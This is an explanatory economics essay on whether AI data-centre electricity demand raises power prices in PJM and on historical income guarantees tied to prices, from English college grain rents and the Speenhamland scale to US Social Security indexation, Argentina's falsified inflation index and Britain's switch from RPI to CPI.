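Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2025 that retail prices tended to rise less in US states where electricity demand had grown faster between 2019 and 2024. This correlation can't show what would have happened to prices without the growth, but new demand could plausibly limit price increases by spreading a utility's fixed costs over more sales. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $500 million a year and annual sales of 10 million megawatt-hours has to recover $50 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another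 2 million megawatt-hours a year and the utility needs no new equipment, the figure falls to about $42. If the data centre requires new lines and plants that add $150 million a year, it rises to about $54. Other customers gain as long as the extra cost is below $100 million a year.

The result therefore depends on how much spare capacity a region has. The Berkeley researchers mostly studied the period before PJM's shortage, and a national comparison of average prices mixes regions with very different amounts of spare capacity. Market rules also matter. Where a utility owns its power stations and a regulator sets its prices, customers mostly pay what those stations cost. In a state like New Jersey, where suppliers buy capacity at auction, a shortage raises the price of both old and new capacity. PJM is strong evidence that AI demand can raise electricity prices when supply is tight, but it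 is a poor basis for predicting bills in regions with spare capacity.

Memory chips show part of the same pattern. The rise in US computer prices in 2026 is consistent with it, but a consumer price index can't separate AI demand from other causes, so this evidence is weaker than the market monitor's. Higher computer prices also harm households less than higher electricity bills do, because people can keep an old laptop for another year.

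### Attempts to protect customers

The price cap has had the largest measurable effect. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, and a 2025 settlement limited the auction price to about $325. In April 2026 FERC approved an extension for two more auctions. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reports that the July 2026 auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, instead of $16.4 billion.

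A cap can also prolong a shortage by making new plants less profitable. The consultancy Brattle estimated that a new gas plant opening in 2028 would need from less than $200 to more than $500 per megawatt per day, depending on the assumptions. If the higher estimates are right, the $325 cap is too low. Lahvis and colleagues reply that grid queues, permits and scarce turbines would prevent a quick response at any price, so without the cap customers would pay much more for little extra reliability. The cap also benefits data centres, which pay the same capped price as everyone else.

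Another approach is to make data centres bring their own supply. In July 2026 PJM's board proposed that new large users starting up after June 2027 should either arrange new capacity or accept being the first to lose power in an emergency. It also planned to offer new power plants a fixed price for 15 years through the special purchase. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, reported in September that FERC had approved only part of that plan because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM had postponed the purchase. Liu writes that FERC rejected a related proposal in October and that PJM then gave up its plan to leave new data centres out of the next auction. FERC has since delayed the special purchase until spring 2027.

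Bowring wants PJM to go further and buy capacity for data centres in a separate auction. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone's capacity comes from the same auction.

States can also set separate tariffs for large users, which typically make a data centre pay for most of the capacity it reserves, whether or not it uses it. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres of more than 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they sign up for. Such tariffs protect other customers if a project fails after the utility has built lines for it, and they discourage speculative requests that inflate forecasts. They can't by themselves stop data centres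 that are built from raising the auction price that every supplier pays. When PJM proposed its special purchase, it said success would depend on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

The next auction will be the first since utilities lowered their forecasts. Bidding is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026, with results on 22 December. The price cap will be $337.83. Consumer advocates from five states have asked FERC to postpone the auction and take large data centres out of the forecast. They cite the market monitor's estimate that going ahead would add $5 billion to $10 billion to customers' costs, and point out that the cap limits the price of each megawatt but not how many megawatts PJM buys.

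None of these measures pays anything back to households, including the tenant whose bill has gone up by $18 a month. The cap limits how far the charge can rise, and the tariffs and supply rules address who pays for future plants. Compensation on a useful scale would have been possible. Divided equally among PJM's 67 million residents, the $29.4 billion would come to about $440 each, or $110 for each year the four auctions cover.

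## Incomes tied to the price of grain: college rents and the Speenhamland scale

A government could compensate households for higher electricity prices by paying them an income that rises with the price of electricity. England has tied incomes to the price of grain in a similar way. From 1576, the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge collected part of their rent in wheat and malt, and from 1795, magistrates in Berkshire raised poor relief whenever the price of bread rose. The grain rents protected the colleges for more than two centuries. The bread scale has a much worse reputation, partly undeserved, and schemes like it led the economist Thomas Malthus to work out how such a guarantee affects the price of scarce food.

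### Rents in wheat and malt

Colleges let their farms on long leases at rents fixed in money, which lost value as silver from the Americas pushed up prices. An Act of 1576, which also covered the schools at Winchester and Eton, required new leases to set at least a third of the old rent in grain. The Act turned this third into a quantity, at 6s 8d a quarter for wheat or 5s a quarter for malt. (A quarter was eight bushels. A pound contained 20 shillings, and a shilling 12 pence.)

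Each year the tenant could deliver the grain or pay its current price. The Act defined this as the price of the best wheat and malt in the local market on the last market day before the rent was due. Korinek and Stiglitz's cash option for energy works the same way.

Parliament also voided any lease without the grain clause and any side agreement between college and tenant to avoid it. The colleges could spend the proceeds only on feeding their members, and a head who allowed any other use could lose his post.

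Adam Smith described the results two centuries later, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). The grain part of the rent was at first worth half as much as the money part. By Smith's time it was usually worth nearly twice as much as the money part, according to the jurist William Blackstone, whom Smith cites. Grain must therefore have become about four times as expensive, and Smith concludes that the old money rents had fallen to about a quarter of their former value. He attributes the whole loss to the falling value of silver, because English coins contained almost as much silver as before.

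An invented farm with an old rent of £6 a year shows what this meant for a college.

| | Wheat at 6s 8d a quarter | Wheat at 26s 8d a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Money part | £4 | £4 |
| Grain part (6 quarters) | £2 | £8 |
| Total rent | £6 | £12 |
| Wheat the total would buy | 18 quarters | 9 quarters |

A rent wholly in money would have bought only 4.5 quarters by the end. The grain clause worked as written, but it covered only a third of the rent, so the amount of wheat the college's rent could buy still fell by half. *Prices and Wages in England* records that rents at Winchester College rose with the trend of prices from 1576 on.

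A grain rent was much less steady over shorter periods. Smith notes that wheat could cost 25 shillings a quarter one year and 50 the next, while wages and most other prices hardly moved. The hypothetical college's six quarters would then be worth £15 instead of £7 10s. The college would be no better off if it ate the grain, but if it sold the grain it could buy twice as much of everything else at its tenant's expense. Smith therefore thought grain was the better measure of value from century to century and silver the better one from year to year.

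Many tenants could bear these swings because they sold grain themselves. Suppose a farmer harvests 100 quarters in a normal year and sells them at 25 shillings, for £125. The next year he harvests 80 and sells them at 50 shillings, for £200. The grain part of his rent doubles, but it rises only from 6 to 7.5 per cent of his sales. But the Act also covered meadow and pasture, and a tenant who kept sheep had no such protection.

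The link to grain could hurt the colleges too. *Estate administration*, a guide to the archives of Magdalen College, Oxford, describes the grain rents as a hedge against inflation that became a liability when grain prices tumbled. An Act of 1858 abolished them. They had never followed the value of the land, since the number of quarters of grain owed stayed the same even if a new tenant would have paid more for the farm. The Property Chronicle reports that colleges eventually replaced the old leases, which had grain rents and entry fees, with "rack rents" set at full market value.

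### The Speenhamland scale

The colleges were landlords with contracts. Farm labourers had a weaker claim. If they could not earn enough to live on, they had a right to relief from their parish, the smallest unit of local government. Each parish paid for this relief through the poor rate, a tax on people who occupied land and houses.

On 6 May 1795, Berkshire's magistrates met at the Pelican Inn in Speenhamland, near Newbury. Bad harvests and war with France had made bread expensive, and food riots had broken out that spring. The magistrates decided not to fix wages by law. They urged farmers to pay more, with little success, and published a scale of minimum weekly incomes based on the price of a "gallon loaf" weighing 8 lb 11 oz (nearly 4 kg). The parish made up the difference for families that earned less.

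When the loaf cost 1s, the scale allowed a man 3s a week, and his wife and each child 1s 6d. For every penny the loaf rose above that, the man got 3d more and each of the others 1d. The Peel Web's *The Speenhamland System 1795* reproduces a table of the resulting incomes, which gives these figures for a couple with two children:

| Price of the loaf | Weekly income | Loaves it would buy |
|---|---|---|
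| 1s | 7s 6d | 7.5 |
| 1s 4d | 9s 6d | 7.1 |

The price of a loaf rose by 33 per cent and the family's income by 27 per cent. The man's allowance was always worth three loaves. His wife and children started with enough for one and a half loaves each, but their increases covered the rise in price of only one loaf each. Together, the family's increases covered the rise in price of six loaves. A family that ate six or fewer could keep buying everything it had bought before, provided its other expenses had not changed, but a family that lived on bread alone had to eat less.

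More people qualified for relief as bread became more expensive. A man with this family who earned 8s a week would get nothing from the parish when the loaf cost 1s, and 1s 6d a week when it cost 1s 4d. At the higher price, earning an extra shilling would reduce his relief by a shilling, so he had little reason to earn it. His employer could also cut his wages to 7s without leaving him poorer, because the parish would make up the difference.

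Speenhamland gave its name to a practice that was already spreading. Berkshire Record Office's *The Speenhamland System 1795* (2011) calls the scale one of many similar systems in use throughout England. The scale never became national law, and parishes differed widely in what they paid.

### The charges of 1834 and the evidence since

In 1834 a royal commission condemned the whole system of relief, on grounds that Clark and Page (2008) set out in *Welfare Reform, 1834*. The commission argued that labourers had no reason to work hard or look for a job if the parish guaranteed them the same income, and that they stayed in poor villages when they could have moved to better-paid towns. It also claimed that they had more children because each child brought an allowance, and that landowners neglected their farms because improvements raised the value on which they were taxed, with the poor rate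 in some parishes as high as 40 per cent. Parliament responded with a law under which able-bodied people were supposed to enter a workhouse to get help.

The economist Mark Blaug challenged this account in 1963. As Clark and Page summarise him, relief payments were too small to change how much people worked or where they lived, and went mostly to the old and the sick. In his view, relief moved money from property owners to the poor with no further loss to the economy.

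Clark and Page used the reform to test the commission's claims. The new law forced large cuts on some parishes and left others almost untouched. Where relief had been more than £0.60 per inhabitant a year, it fell from an average of £1.07 to £0.68. Elsewhere it fell only from £0.42 to £0.40. If relief had merely moved money from landowners to the poor, every £1 cut from the poor rate should have raised land rents by £1. If it had also made labourers idle and caused farms to be neglected, rents should have risen by more.

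Using 2,207 rural parishes, they estimate that rents rose by only £0.25 for each £1 of relief cut. They infer that much of the lost relief had been subsidising wages, so that farmers had to pay their workers more when it stopped. They also compare population growth between 1831 and 1841 and find no sign that the cuts drove people out of the villages.

The estimate is uncertain, partly because it depends on adjustments for differences between counties and for local features such as population density. Without those adjustments it is £1.04, with a margin of error that reaches about £1.60, which would be high enough to support the commission. Rents from before the reform are also rough, since Clark and Page had to infer each parish's rent from individual plots. Still, neither version of the estimate shows the large waste that the commission described.

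If relief did subsidise wages, employers captured part of a guarantee meant for labourers. The historian George Boyer argued in 1990 that they did this deliberately. Farmers had a say in how their parish ran relief, so they could lay men off in winter and let other taxpayers help support them until the next harvest. Clark and Page doubt that this explains where relief was generous, because towns in the south-east also paid far more per head (£0.78) than towns in the north (£0.25), although few of their inhabitants farmed. Boyer did agree with the commission that relief increased the number of births, which his own findings supported.

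A team led by David Green estimates in *The new poor law and the health of the population* (2026) that the cuts raised death rates among children aged one to four by 8 to 10 per cent and reduced rural life expectancy by 2 to 4 per cent. Eric Melander and Martina Miotto found that large increases in crime followed in the counties with the largest cuts, according to the University of Warwick's *The impact of welfare reforms* (2025).

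All this research concerns how much relief parishes paid. It doesn't test the effect of tying relief to the price of bread. The main danger of doing so is that it could push up the price of grain, and comparisons between parishes could easily miss this. Grain moved between districts, so if allowances in Berkshire raised its price, people in less generous parishes paid more too.

### Malthus on the price of scarce food

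Thomas Malthus wrote about this danger in his 1800 pamphlet *An Investigation of the Cause of the Present High Price of Provisions*. He asked why wheat had risen to more than three times its former price after the poor harvest of 1799. That year he had travelled through part of Sweden where the shortage was much worse and people were making bread from fir bark and sorrel, yet rye there had only doubled in price. Malthus blamed the English parishes for raising allowances in proportion to the price of grain, while many people in England blamed greedy dealers.

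He imagines 50 people who want a commodity when there is enough for only 40. The price settles at two shillings, which is what the fortieth-richest buyer can afford, and the poorest ten go without. Someone then gives each of those ten a shilling, and all 50 can now pay two shillings. There are still only 40 units, so the price rises, perhaps to half a crown (two and a half shillings), until ten people again cannot afford it. Another gift would raise the price again and still leave ten people without, though not necessarily the same ten.

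Malthus thought he had watched this happen. Labourers told the magistrates they could no longer afford bread, and the magistrates raised allowances to match the new price. The labourers then bought nearly as much flour as usual, stocks ran down too fast, and dealers who expected a worse shortage held grain back. The price rose again, and the labourers returned to the magistrates. In many parishes the poor rate rose from 4 to 14 shillings in the pound. Malthus estimated that wheat reached nearly £40 a load, when it would otherwise have stopped at £20 or £25.

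That lower figure is Malthus's judgement, and the comparison with Sweden is weak support for it. England was also richer than Sweden, and richer buyers can bid more for scarce grain even without allowances. Malthus treats the country's wealth as part of the cause. The mechanism he described is sound, but his evidence can't show how much of the price rise it produced.

### The arithmetic of a guarantee when supply is fixed

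A simplified market shows when indexation raises the price and who gets less grain as a result. Suppose a normal harvest is 100 units of grain and people spend 1,000 in total, so each unit costs 10. Sixty people each have a guaranteed income that buys one unit. Together they spend 600, and everyone else spends 400 on the other 40 units. Then the harvest falls to 80 units.

| | Price | Grain for the 60 with the guarantee | Grain for the other buyers |
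|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Poor harvest, no indexation | 12.5 | 48 | 32 |
| Poor harvest, indexation paid for by a tax on the other buyers | 12.5 | 60 | 20 |
| Poor harvest, indexation paid for with new money | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Without indexation, the same 1,000 buys 80 units at 12.5 each, and everyone loses a fifth of their grain. With indexation, the 60 people need 750 to buy a unit each. If the state takes the extra 150 from money the other buyers would have spent on grain, total spending stays at 1,000 and the price stays at 12.5. The other buyers have 250 left, which buys 20 units, so they lose half of their grain.

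If the state creates the money instead, the other buyers still have 400 to spend. Raising the allowance to match a price of 12.5 brings total spending to 1,150 and pushes the price up to 14.4. Matching that price pushes it to 15.8, and the next adjustment to 16.8. These are the rounds that Malthus described, and they lead to a price of 20. The general formula is

price = other buyers' money ÷ (harvest − guaranteed quantity)

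which here is 400 ÷ (80 − 60). The other buyers end up with 20 units, the same as under the tax. The new money has doubled the price without adding any grain.

Malthus's parishes paid for relief by taxation. In this example, a tax leaves the price at 12.5 only if taxpayers pay it by buying less grain. Rich taxpayers are more likely to save less or buy fewer luxuries. If the other buyers still spend 400 on grain after paying the tax, the price rises to 20, as it does with new money. A tax-funded guarantee could therefore have had the effect Malthus claimed.

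The price rises steeply as the harvest falls towards the guaranteed quantity. If the other buyers keep spending 400, the price is 80 when the harvest is 65 units and 400 when it is 61. Below 60 units, there is too little grain to meet the guarantee at any price. Malthus used a case like this to attack a proposal to tie all wages to food prices. He argued that if a quarter of the country's food were missing and everyone could still afford their usual share, nobody would have a reason to economise. They would eat normally for nine months, and then "all the people would starve together".

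Partial indexation is less dangerous. If each allowance rises by only 80 per cent of the increase in the price of a unit, roughly the share of a rise in bread prices that the Speenhamland scale covered for the family of four, and new money funds the rise, the price settles at 16.25 instead of 20. The 60 people get 0.92 of a unit each and the other buyers share 24.6, so everyone eats somewhat less. Indexes that cover many goods have a similar effect when only one price jumps.

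### Who should go short?

Despite his argument about prices, Malthus defended the allowances of 1800 as one of the best available forms of relief. He estimated that even after imports the country was a fifth or a sixth short of its usual grain. Without allowances, he thought, almost all the shortage would have fallen on the poorest two or three million of the country's ten million people, and many would have starved. The allowances spread it over five or six million. The high price also made people in every class economise, attracted imports and encouraged farmers to grow more.

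The example can show why the poor would have fared so badly. In it, without indexation, everyone kept spending the same amount on grain, so everyone lost a fifth. But richer people usually pay more to keep eating. If the other buyers take their full 40 units whatever the price, and the 60 people still have only 600 between them, the price settles at 15 and each of the 60 gets two-thirds of a unit. The whole shortage then falls on the 60, whereas full indexation would shift it to the other buyers. In both cases, the supply of grain grows only if the price rises enough to attract more.

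Until new power stations opened, an electricity guarantee would also shift a shortage from the people it covered to other buyers. Many people would be content if data centres had to cut back. But any data centre that could outbid households would keep its power, and most of the shortage would then fall on households that earned slightly too much to qualify. The guarantee would protect some people of modest means at the expense of others, as happened in 1800.

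## Benefits tied to a general price index: US Social Security and Argentina

The Speenhamland scale followed the price of one food, but most modern guarantees follow a consumer price index. Social Security, the US public system of pensions and disability benefits, has done so since 1975. Its yearly increases have kept up well with average prices, although the first formula contained a mistake that Congress corrected within five years. Argentina's government, starting in 2007, falsified the price index that determined what it owed its lenders.

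### How the yearly adjustment works

Social Security paid its first monthly benefits in January 1940, and Congress did not raise them until September 1950. By then prices had risen by 75.5 per cent, according to *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*, a legislative history by former congressional staff members Kelley and Humphreys. An unchanged benefit bought only 57 per cent of what it had bought at the start. Later Congresses raised benefits more often, usually by more than prices had risen, but retirees still had to wait for each new law. In 1972 Congress made the increases automatic, starting in 1975.

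The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* gives the current rule, which adjusts benefits in line with the CPI-W, a consumer price index based on what urban wage earners and clerical workers buy. Officials average the index for July, August and September, compare the result with the same average from the last year that produced an increase, and round the change to the nearest tenth of a per cent. Recipients get the new amount in January.

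For January 2027, ustax.tools' *Social Security COLA 2027* lists averages of 317.265 for 2025 and 328.746 for 2026. The calculation is

(328.746 − 317.265) ÷ 317.265 = 0.0362

which rounds to 3.6 per cent. About 76 million people will receive it, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). If the tenant's $2,000 a month came from Social Security, she would get another $72.

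The comparison with the last year that produced an increase matters only after prices have fallen. Suppose the index goes from 100 to 98 and then to 101 the next year. When it falls to 98, benefits stay the same because the law does not allow cuts. When it reaches 101, benefits rise by 1 per cent, measured from 100, although prices have risen by 3.1 per cent since the year before. Something similar happened after 2009, when recipients got a 5.8 per cent increase, followed by none in 2010 or 2011. Until 1986, the law also withheld any increase when prices had risen by less than 3 per cent (Huston, Davies and Breslauer, *Social Security*, a report for Congress, 2021).

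For people already receiving benefits, the automatic rule has kept payments nearly in line with prices, as Congress wanted. Kelley and Humphreys' figures imply that benefits rose by 164 per cent between June 1975 and December 1993, while the CPI-W rose by 166 per cent.

### The formula that counted inflation twice

The 1972 law mistakenly counted inflation twice when setting benefits for people who had not yet retired. It based a new retiree's benefit on percentages of the worker's average past wage, with a higher percentage for the first part of the wage. The percentages rose with prices, but inflation also pushes up wages, so it raised the benefit a second time through the average wage. An introduction to the Social Security Administration's *Consultant Panel on Social Security (1976)* calls this a "double-indexing error".

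Suppose the formula pays 60 per cent of the first $100 of a worker's average monthly wage and 20 per cent of the rest, and that this average keeps pace with current wages. A worker with an average of $400 gets $120, or 30 per cent of that average. The table shows the benefit of a similar worker who retires a year later.

| Growth over the year | Percentages in the formula | Average wage | New benefit | Share of wage |
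|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 20 | $400 | $120.00 | 30.0% |
| Wages 10%, prices 5% | 63 and 21 | $440 | $134.40 | 30.5% |
| Wages 10%, prices 10% | 66 and 22 | $440 | $140.80 | 32.0% |
| Wages 5%, prices 10% | 66 and 22 | $420 | $136.40 | 32.5% |

When wages grow twice as fast as prices, the flaw has little effect. The extra wages count only at the lower percentage, which reduces the benefit as a share of the wage, but the rising percentages raise it again. Congress had planned on roughly that pattern, with wages growing by 5 per cent a year and prices by 2.75 per cent. When both rise by 10 per cent, a new retiree gets 17 per cent more than someone who retired the year before, although a dollar has lost only about a tenth of its value. After ten such years, the benefit would be 62 per cent of the wage.

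Inflation averaged nearly 8 per cent in the 1970s and exceeded wage growth, according to the Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue, which Congress set up in 1992. For an average earner retiring at 65, benefits rose from 34 per cent of previous earnings in 1970 to 42 per cent in 1974. Congress itself raised benefits by 47 per cent between January 1970 and June 1974, while prices rose by 30 per cent. The commission blames the old law, but that law's automatic increases had not yet begun. The formula's damage was mostly still to come, and the commission calculated that an unchanged formula would have raised benefits to 70 per cent of previous earnings by the end of the 1990s.

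Senator Frank Church had proposed the law on 28 June 1972 as an amendment to a bill that raised the federal debt limit and had to be enacted by 1 July. Both houses approved it within two days, before their committees could examine the economic forecasts on which its financing now depended.

Actuaries noticed the problem fairly quickly, because the system's trustees had to publish long-range accounts every year. The trustees' 1974 report implied that taxes would need to rise by 27 per cent to pay for promised benefits. The Senate asked a panel under William Hsiao for a second opinion, and the panel put the necessary rise at 55 per cent. It attributed about half of the deficit to falling birth rates and half to a formula that "responds irrationally to changes in the rate of inflation".

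Congress separated the two adjustments in 1977. Officials now restate a worker's past wages at recent wage levels and apply fixed percentages: 90 per cent of the lowest band, 32 per cent of the middle one and 15 per cent of the highest. Price increases raise the benefit only from age 62. Snee and Ross, in *Social Security Amendments of 1977*, credit this change with closing more than half of a long-range deficit of over 8 per cent of taxable wages.

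The repair caused complaints for decades. Congress let everyone born before 1917 keep the old formula, so people born just afterwards often received much less than slightly older people with similar careers. Members of Congress introduced more than 100 bills to compensate them. In 1994 a commission recommended against compensation, reasoning that the older group had received too much.

The current formula also ties a person's starting benefit to wages, which is a weakness if AI makes wages fall. Huston and colleagues examined this problem because of fears that the pandemic would reduce the average wage in 2020. The formula adjusts the past earnings of people born in 1960 to that year's average wage. If AI cut average wages by 10 per cent, people turning 60 that year would start with benefits about 10 per cent lower, whatever had happened to prices. The yearly adjustment would then keep their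 benefits lower for life.

### Why an accurate index can miss a household's losses

Most Social Security recipients are not in the group whose spending determines their benefit increases. The CPI-W, the index used to set those increases, covers only households that get more than half of their income from clerical or wage work and include someone employed for at least 37 weeks of the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that these households make up about 30 per cent of the population. The index excludes couples living on their pensions and anyone outside urban areas.

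In the year to August 2026 the CPI-W rose by 3.5 per cent. Over the same period, prices for all urban consumers rose by 27.4 per cent for petrol, 3.8 per cent for electricity and 1.6 per cent for medical care. A rural retiree who spent a tenth of her income on petrol needed 2.7 per cent more income to keep buying the same amount, but she got the same adjustment as a retiree who had stopped driving.

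Rents raise a different difficulty, because the index averages new tenancies with old ones. Suppose landlords charge new tenants 20 per cent more but leave sitting tenants' rents unchanged, and a fifth of tenants move during the year. The average rent rises by 4 per cent, but a tenant who had to move needs five times as much help as that average implies. If data centres or their well-paid staff made a district expensive, people forced to look for a new home would face higher rents well before the national index reflected them.

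Statisticians also have to decide how to account for people switching to cheaper goods. Suppose a household buys 50 portions of beef and 50 of chicken at $1 each, and beef doubles in price. The original basket now costs $150, an increase of 50 per cent. If the household switches to 25 portions of beef and 75 of chicken, it spends $125. A chained index, which uses spending shares from both before and after the change, then rises by about 37 per cent. If the household had kept buying the same amounts, the index would have risen by almost the full 50 per cent.

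A chained index therefore lowers payments only as far as the average buyer switches to cheaper substitutes. This is a reasonable correction for meat, but it would be less fair for electricity if homeowners could install solar panels and tenants could not, because the homeowners' savings would reduce the increase both groups receive.

Improvements in quality have a similar effect. If a laptop still costs $1,000 but works much better, statisticians may record a lower price for the same quality. Suppose electronics make up a tenth of the basket and their quality-adjusted prices fall by 20 per cent, while shop prices stay the same. The index is then 2 points lower than it would be if it used shop prices alone, and a recipient on $2,000 a month gets $40 less. She may well have a better laptop, but that doesn't help her pay the rent. AI could widen this gap if it improves software and devices quickly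 while housing and power become more expensive.

Finally, the yearly adjustment is always late. January's payment reflects prices from around the previous August, and by December those prices are 16 months old. With steady inflation of 3.6 per cent a year, the payment would buy about 3 per cent less, on average, than one adjusted every month without delay. A sudden rise does more harm. The increase for January 2023 was 8.7 per cent, so in the summer of 2022 someone on $2,000 a month already needed $174 more a month to keep up with prices. The increase did not arrive until January, and it did not make up for the earlier months. The same thing had begun to happen on a smaller scale by September 2026, when fuel was pushing prices up (Horsley, 2026, *Inflation sizzled in September*). That month's index already stood 0.6 per cent above the average that set the 2027 increase.

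### What another index would pay

Critics of the CPI-W disagree about the direction of its error. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, argues in *SSA Announces 2.8-percent Social Security COLA for 2026* that the index tends to overstate inflation. Using the chained index instead would usually raise benefits by less. Campaigners for retirees prefer an experimental index that the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates for people aged 62 and over, who spend more of their money on housing and medical care. That index has usually risen faster than the CPI-W.

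Social Security's actuaries have generally assumed that the index for older people would raise the annual adjustment by about 0.2 percentage points, and that the chained index would lower it by about 0.3. If the CPI-W rises by 2.5 per cent a year, those differences would affect a benefit of $2,000 a month as follows.

| Index | Yearly increase | Monthly benefit after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Index for older people | 2.7% | $3,410 |
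| CPI-W | 2.5% | $3,280 |
| Chained index | 2.2% | $3,090 |

By the end, the highest index gives a benefit $320 a month larger than the lowest, a difference of about a tenth of the benefit. Actual gaps between the indexes vary from year to year. In the year to August 2026, the chained index rose by 3.3 per cent, only 0.2 points less than the CPI-W. The index for older people may have risen more slowly than the CPI-W that year, because petrol caused much of the inflation and medical care prices rose little.

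The chained index also has a practical drawback, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the figures for up to a year as it learns what people bought. A benefit tied to the index would depend on provisional figures or need correcting later.

### The month without a price index

A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 stopped most of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' work, including price collection. By luck, the bureau had already collected September's prices, the last it needed for the Social Security adjustment. The announcement moved from 15 to 24 October (BenefitsPRO, 2025), and the 2.8 per cent increase arrived in January as usual.

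The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect October's prices retroactively and never published an index for that month. A year later, its *Real Earnings* (2026) still listed the monthly changes for October and November as unavailable. For rents, the bureau carried earlier figures forward. This in effect counted October as a month without rent increases and held measured inflation down until staff surveyed the same homes again in the spring.

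Holders of inflation-linked US government bonds needed an October figure because the index determines what the Treasury owes them each day. The bonds' terms already required the Treasury to assume that prices had kept rising at the average pace of the previous 12 months. Prices had risen by 3.0 per cent in the year to September, so the Treasury added about 0.25 per cent for October. Social Security's published formula has no such fallback. If the shutdown had begun a month earlier, one of the three figures in the average would have been missing, and officials would have had to improvise an increase for more than 70 million people.

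### Argentina's falsified index

Argentina had issued peso bonds whose principal rose with the consumer price index. In early 2007, with inflation rising and an election due that year, Néstor Kirchner's government removed the official responsible for the index at INDEC, the national statistics office. Government appointees took over the calculation, and reported inflation soon fell well below the inflation that shoppers and provincial statistics offices were finding.

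The economist Alberto Cavallo tested the official figures in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013). Between October 2007 and March 2011, he collected daily prices from the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the inflation rates he calculated from these prices were close to the official ones. In Argentina, he found inflation of about 20 per cent a year, while the official rate was about 8 per cent.

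This is strong evidence because a method that simply exaggerated inflation should also have done so in the other four countries. Supermarket prices leave out rent and most services, so Cavallo's index is a less reliable guide to the exact rate of inflation. But no plausible mix of rents and services would explain a gap of 12 points a year.

A bond of 1,000 pesos illustrates what the government gained.

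| | Principal after four years | What it would buy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rise 20% a year and the index records it | 2,074 pesos | 100% |
| Prices rise 20% a year and the index records 8% | 1,360 pesos | 66% |

The state saves about 710 pesos, and the holder loses the same amount. The total saving across all the bonds is harder to establish because it depends on the true inflation rate and on how many bonds fell due each year. Someone who bought in 2006 bore the whole loss, while someone who bought in 2010 knew the index was false and could insist on a lower price. For the same reason, a government that cheats on old debt can expect to pay more when it next borrows.

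Pensions were less exposed because a 2008 law tied them to wages and tax revenue. A basic income linked to the official index would have lost value as the bonds did, and its recipients, unlike bondholders, could not have sold their claims when they saw what was happening.

The government also tried to suppress other estimates. In 2011 it fined private consultancies that published their own inflation figures, and opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began announcing an average of those figures instead. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for its inaccurate data, the first time it had censured any country for this. Officials did not replace the index until 2014, and economists continued to doubt the new one.

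The government elected in late 2015 declared a statistical emergency and suspended the index. INDEC began publishing a new one in June 2016, and the International Monetary Fund lifted its censure that November. INDEC now warns readers to treat its figures from January 2007 to December 2015 with caution, which helps researchers but does not restore what holders of the bonds lost.

A dispute in early 2026 was about the index's basket, not whether prices were reported honestly. Argentina's index still used weights from a 2004-2005 household survey. INDEC had prepared a new basket from a 2017-2018 survey, with more weight on housing, utilities and other services, and planned to introduce it with the January 2026 figures. Javier Milei's government postponed it, saying it wanted to bring inflation down further first, and Marco Lavagna, the head of INDEC, resigned.

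There is no evidence that anyone altered prices this time, and an old basket can overstate or understate inflation. But the delay mattered most for the goods that a resource shock would make more expensive. Suppose housing and utilities prices rise by 60 per cent and all other prices by 30 per cent. The index rises by 33 per cent if housing and utilities have a weight of 10 per cent, and by 34.5 per cent if they have a weight of 15 per cent. A government that owes index-linked payments saves money by keeping the lower weight, whatever its reasons.

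### Britain's change of index

A government can also pay less by choosing a different index, without altering the statistics. In 2010 Britain's coalition government announced that from April 2011 public service pensions and many benefits would follow the consumer prices index (CPI) instead of the retail prices index (RPI), which usually rises faster. The first increase was 3.1 per cent under the CPI and would have been 4.6 per cent under the RPI, so a pension of £10,000 rose by £310 instead of £460.

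The RPI and CPI differ partly because of housing costs and partly because they average prices differently. Suppose one shop doubles the price of a shirt from £10 to £20 and another halves it from £20 to £10. For such items, the RPI averages the two ratios, 2 and 0.5, which gives 1.25, a rise of 25 per cent. The CPI mostly uses a geometric average, the square root of 2 × 0.5, which gives 1, or no change. The CPI's result is more sensible here because shoppers face the same two prices as before. Britain's statistics authority withdrew the RPI's status as a national statistic in 2013.

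The change was therefore defensible as well as lawful, but it was expensive for pensioners. A lasting difference of 0.9 points a year would leave a pension about 16 per cent lower after 20 years. The government also kept the RPI where a faster-rising index brought in more money, as with student loan interest. In 2019 a House of Lords committee criticised this as "index shopping".

Trade unions challenged the switch in court and lost, because the law required ministers to protect pensions against rises in the general level of prices but did not specify which index to use. Some private pension schemes had rules that specified the RPI. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the charity Barnardo's could not move its scheme to the CPI while the RPI was still being published.

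### Which safeguards worked

Naming the index protected members of the Barnardo's scheme but tied the charity to a poor measure. The Argentine bonds also named their index, but this did not protect bondholders once the government controlled the people who calculated it. They would have needed a clause that switched the bonds to another measure if the official one lost its independence. The US Treasury's rule for a missing month of index data is a modest example of such planning, and it worked because officials had written it before anyone knew who would gain from it.

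Independent measurement exposed the Argentine fraud, and it has become much cheaper now that statisticians can collect prices online. Cavallo needed no cooperation from INDEC to build his index. But bondholders could not use it to claim payment, and eight years passed before the official figures improved. An outside index would have been more useful to them if their contracts had given it some legal force.

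American institutions did better at correcting honest mistakes. The trustees reported the cost of the 1972 formula in their yearly accounts before the automatic increases began, and two outside panels confirmed it. Congress also passed a law raising the increase for 2000 from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent after the Bureau of Labor Statistics found a mistake in its index.

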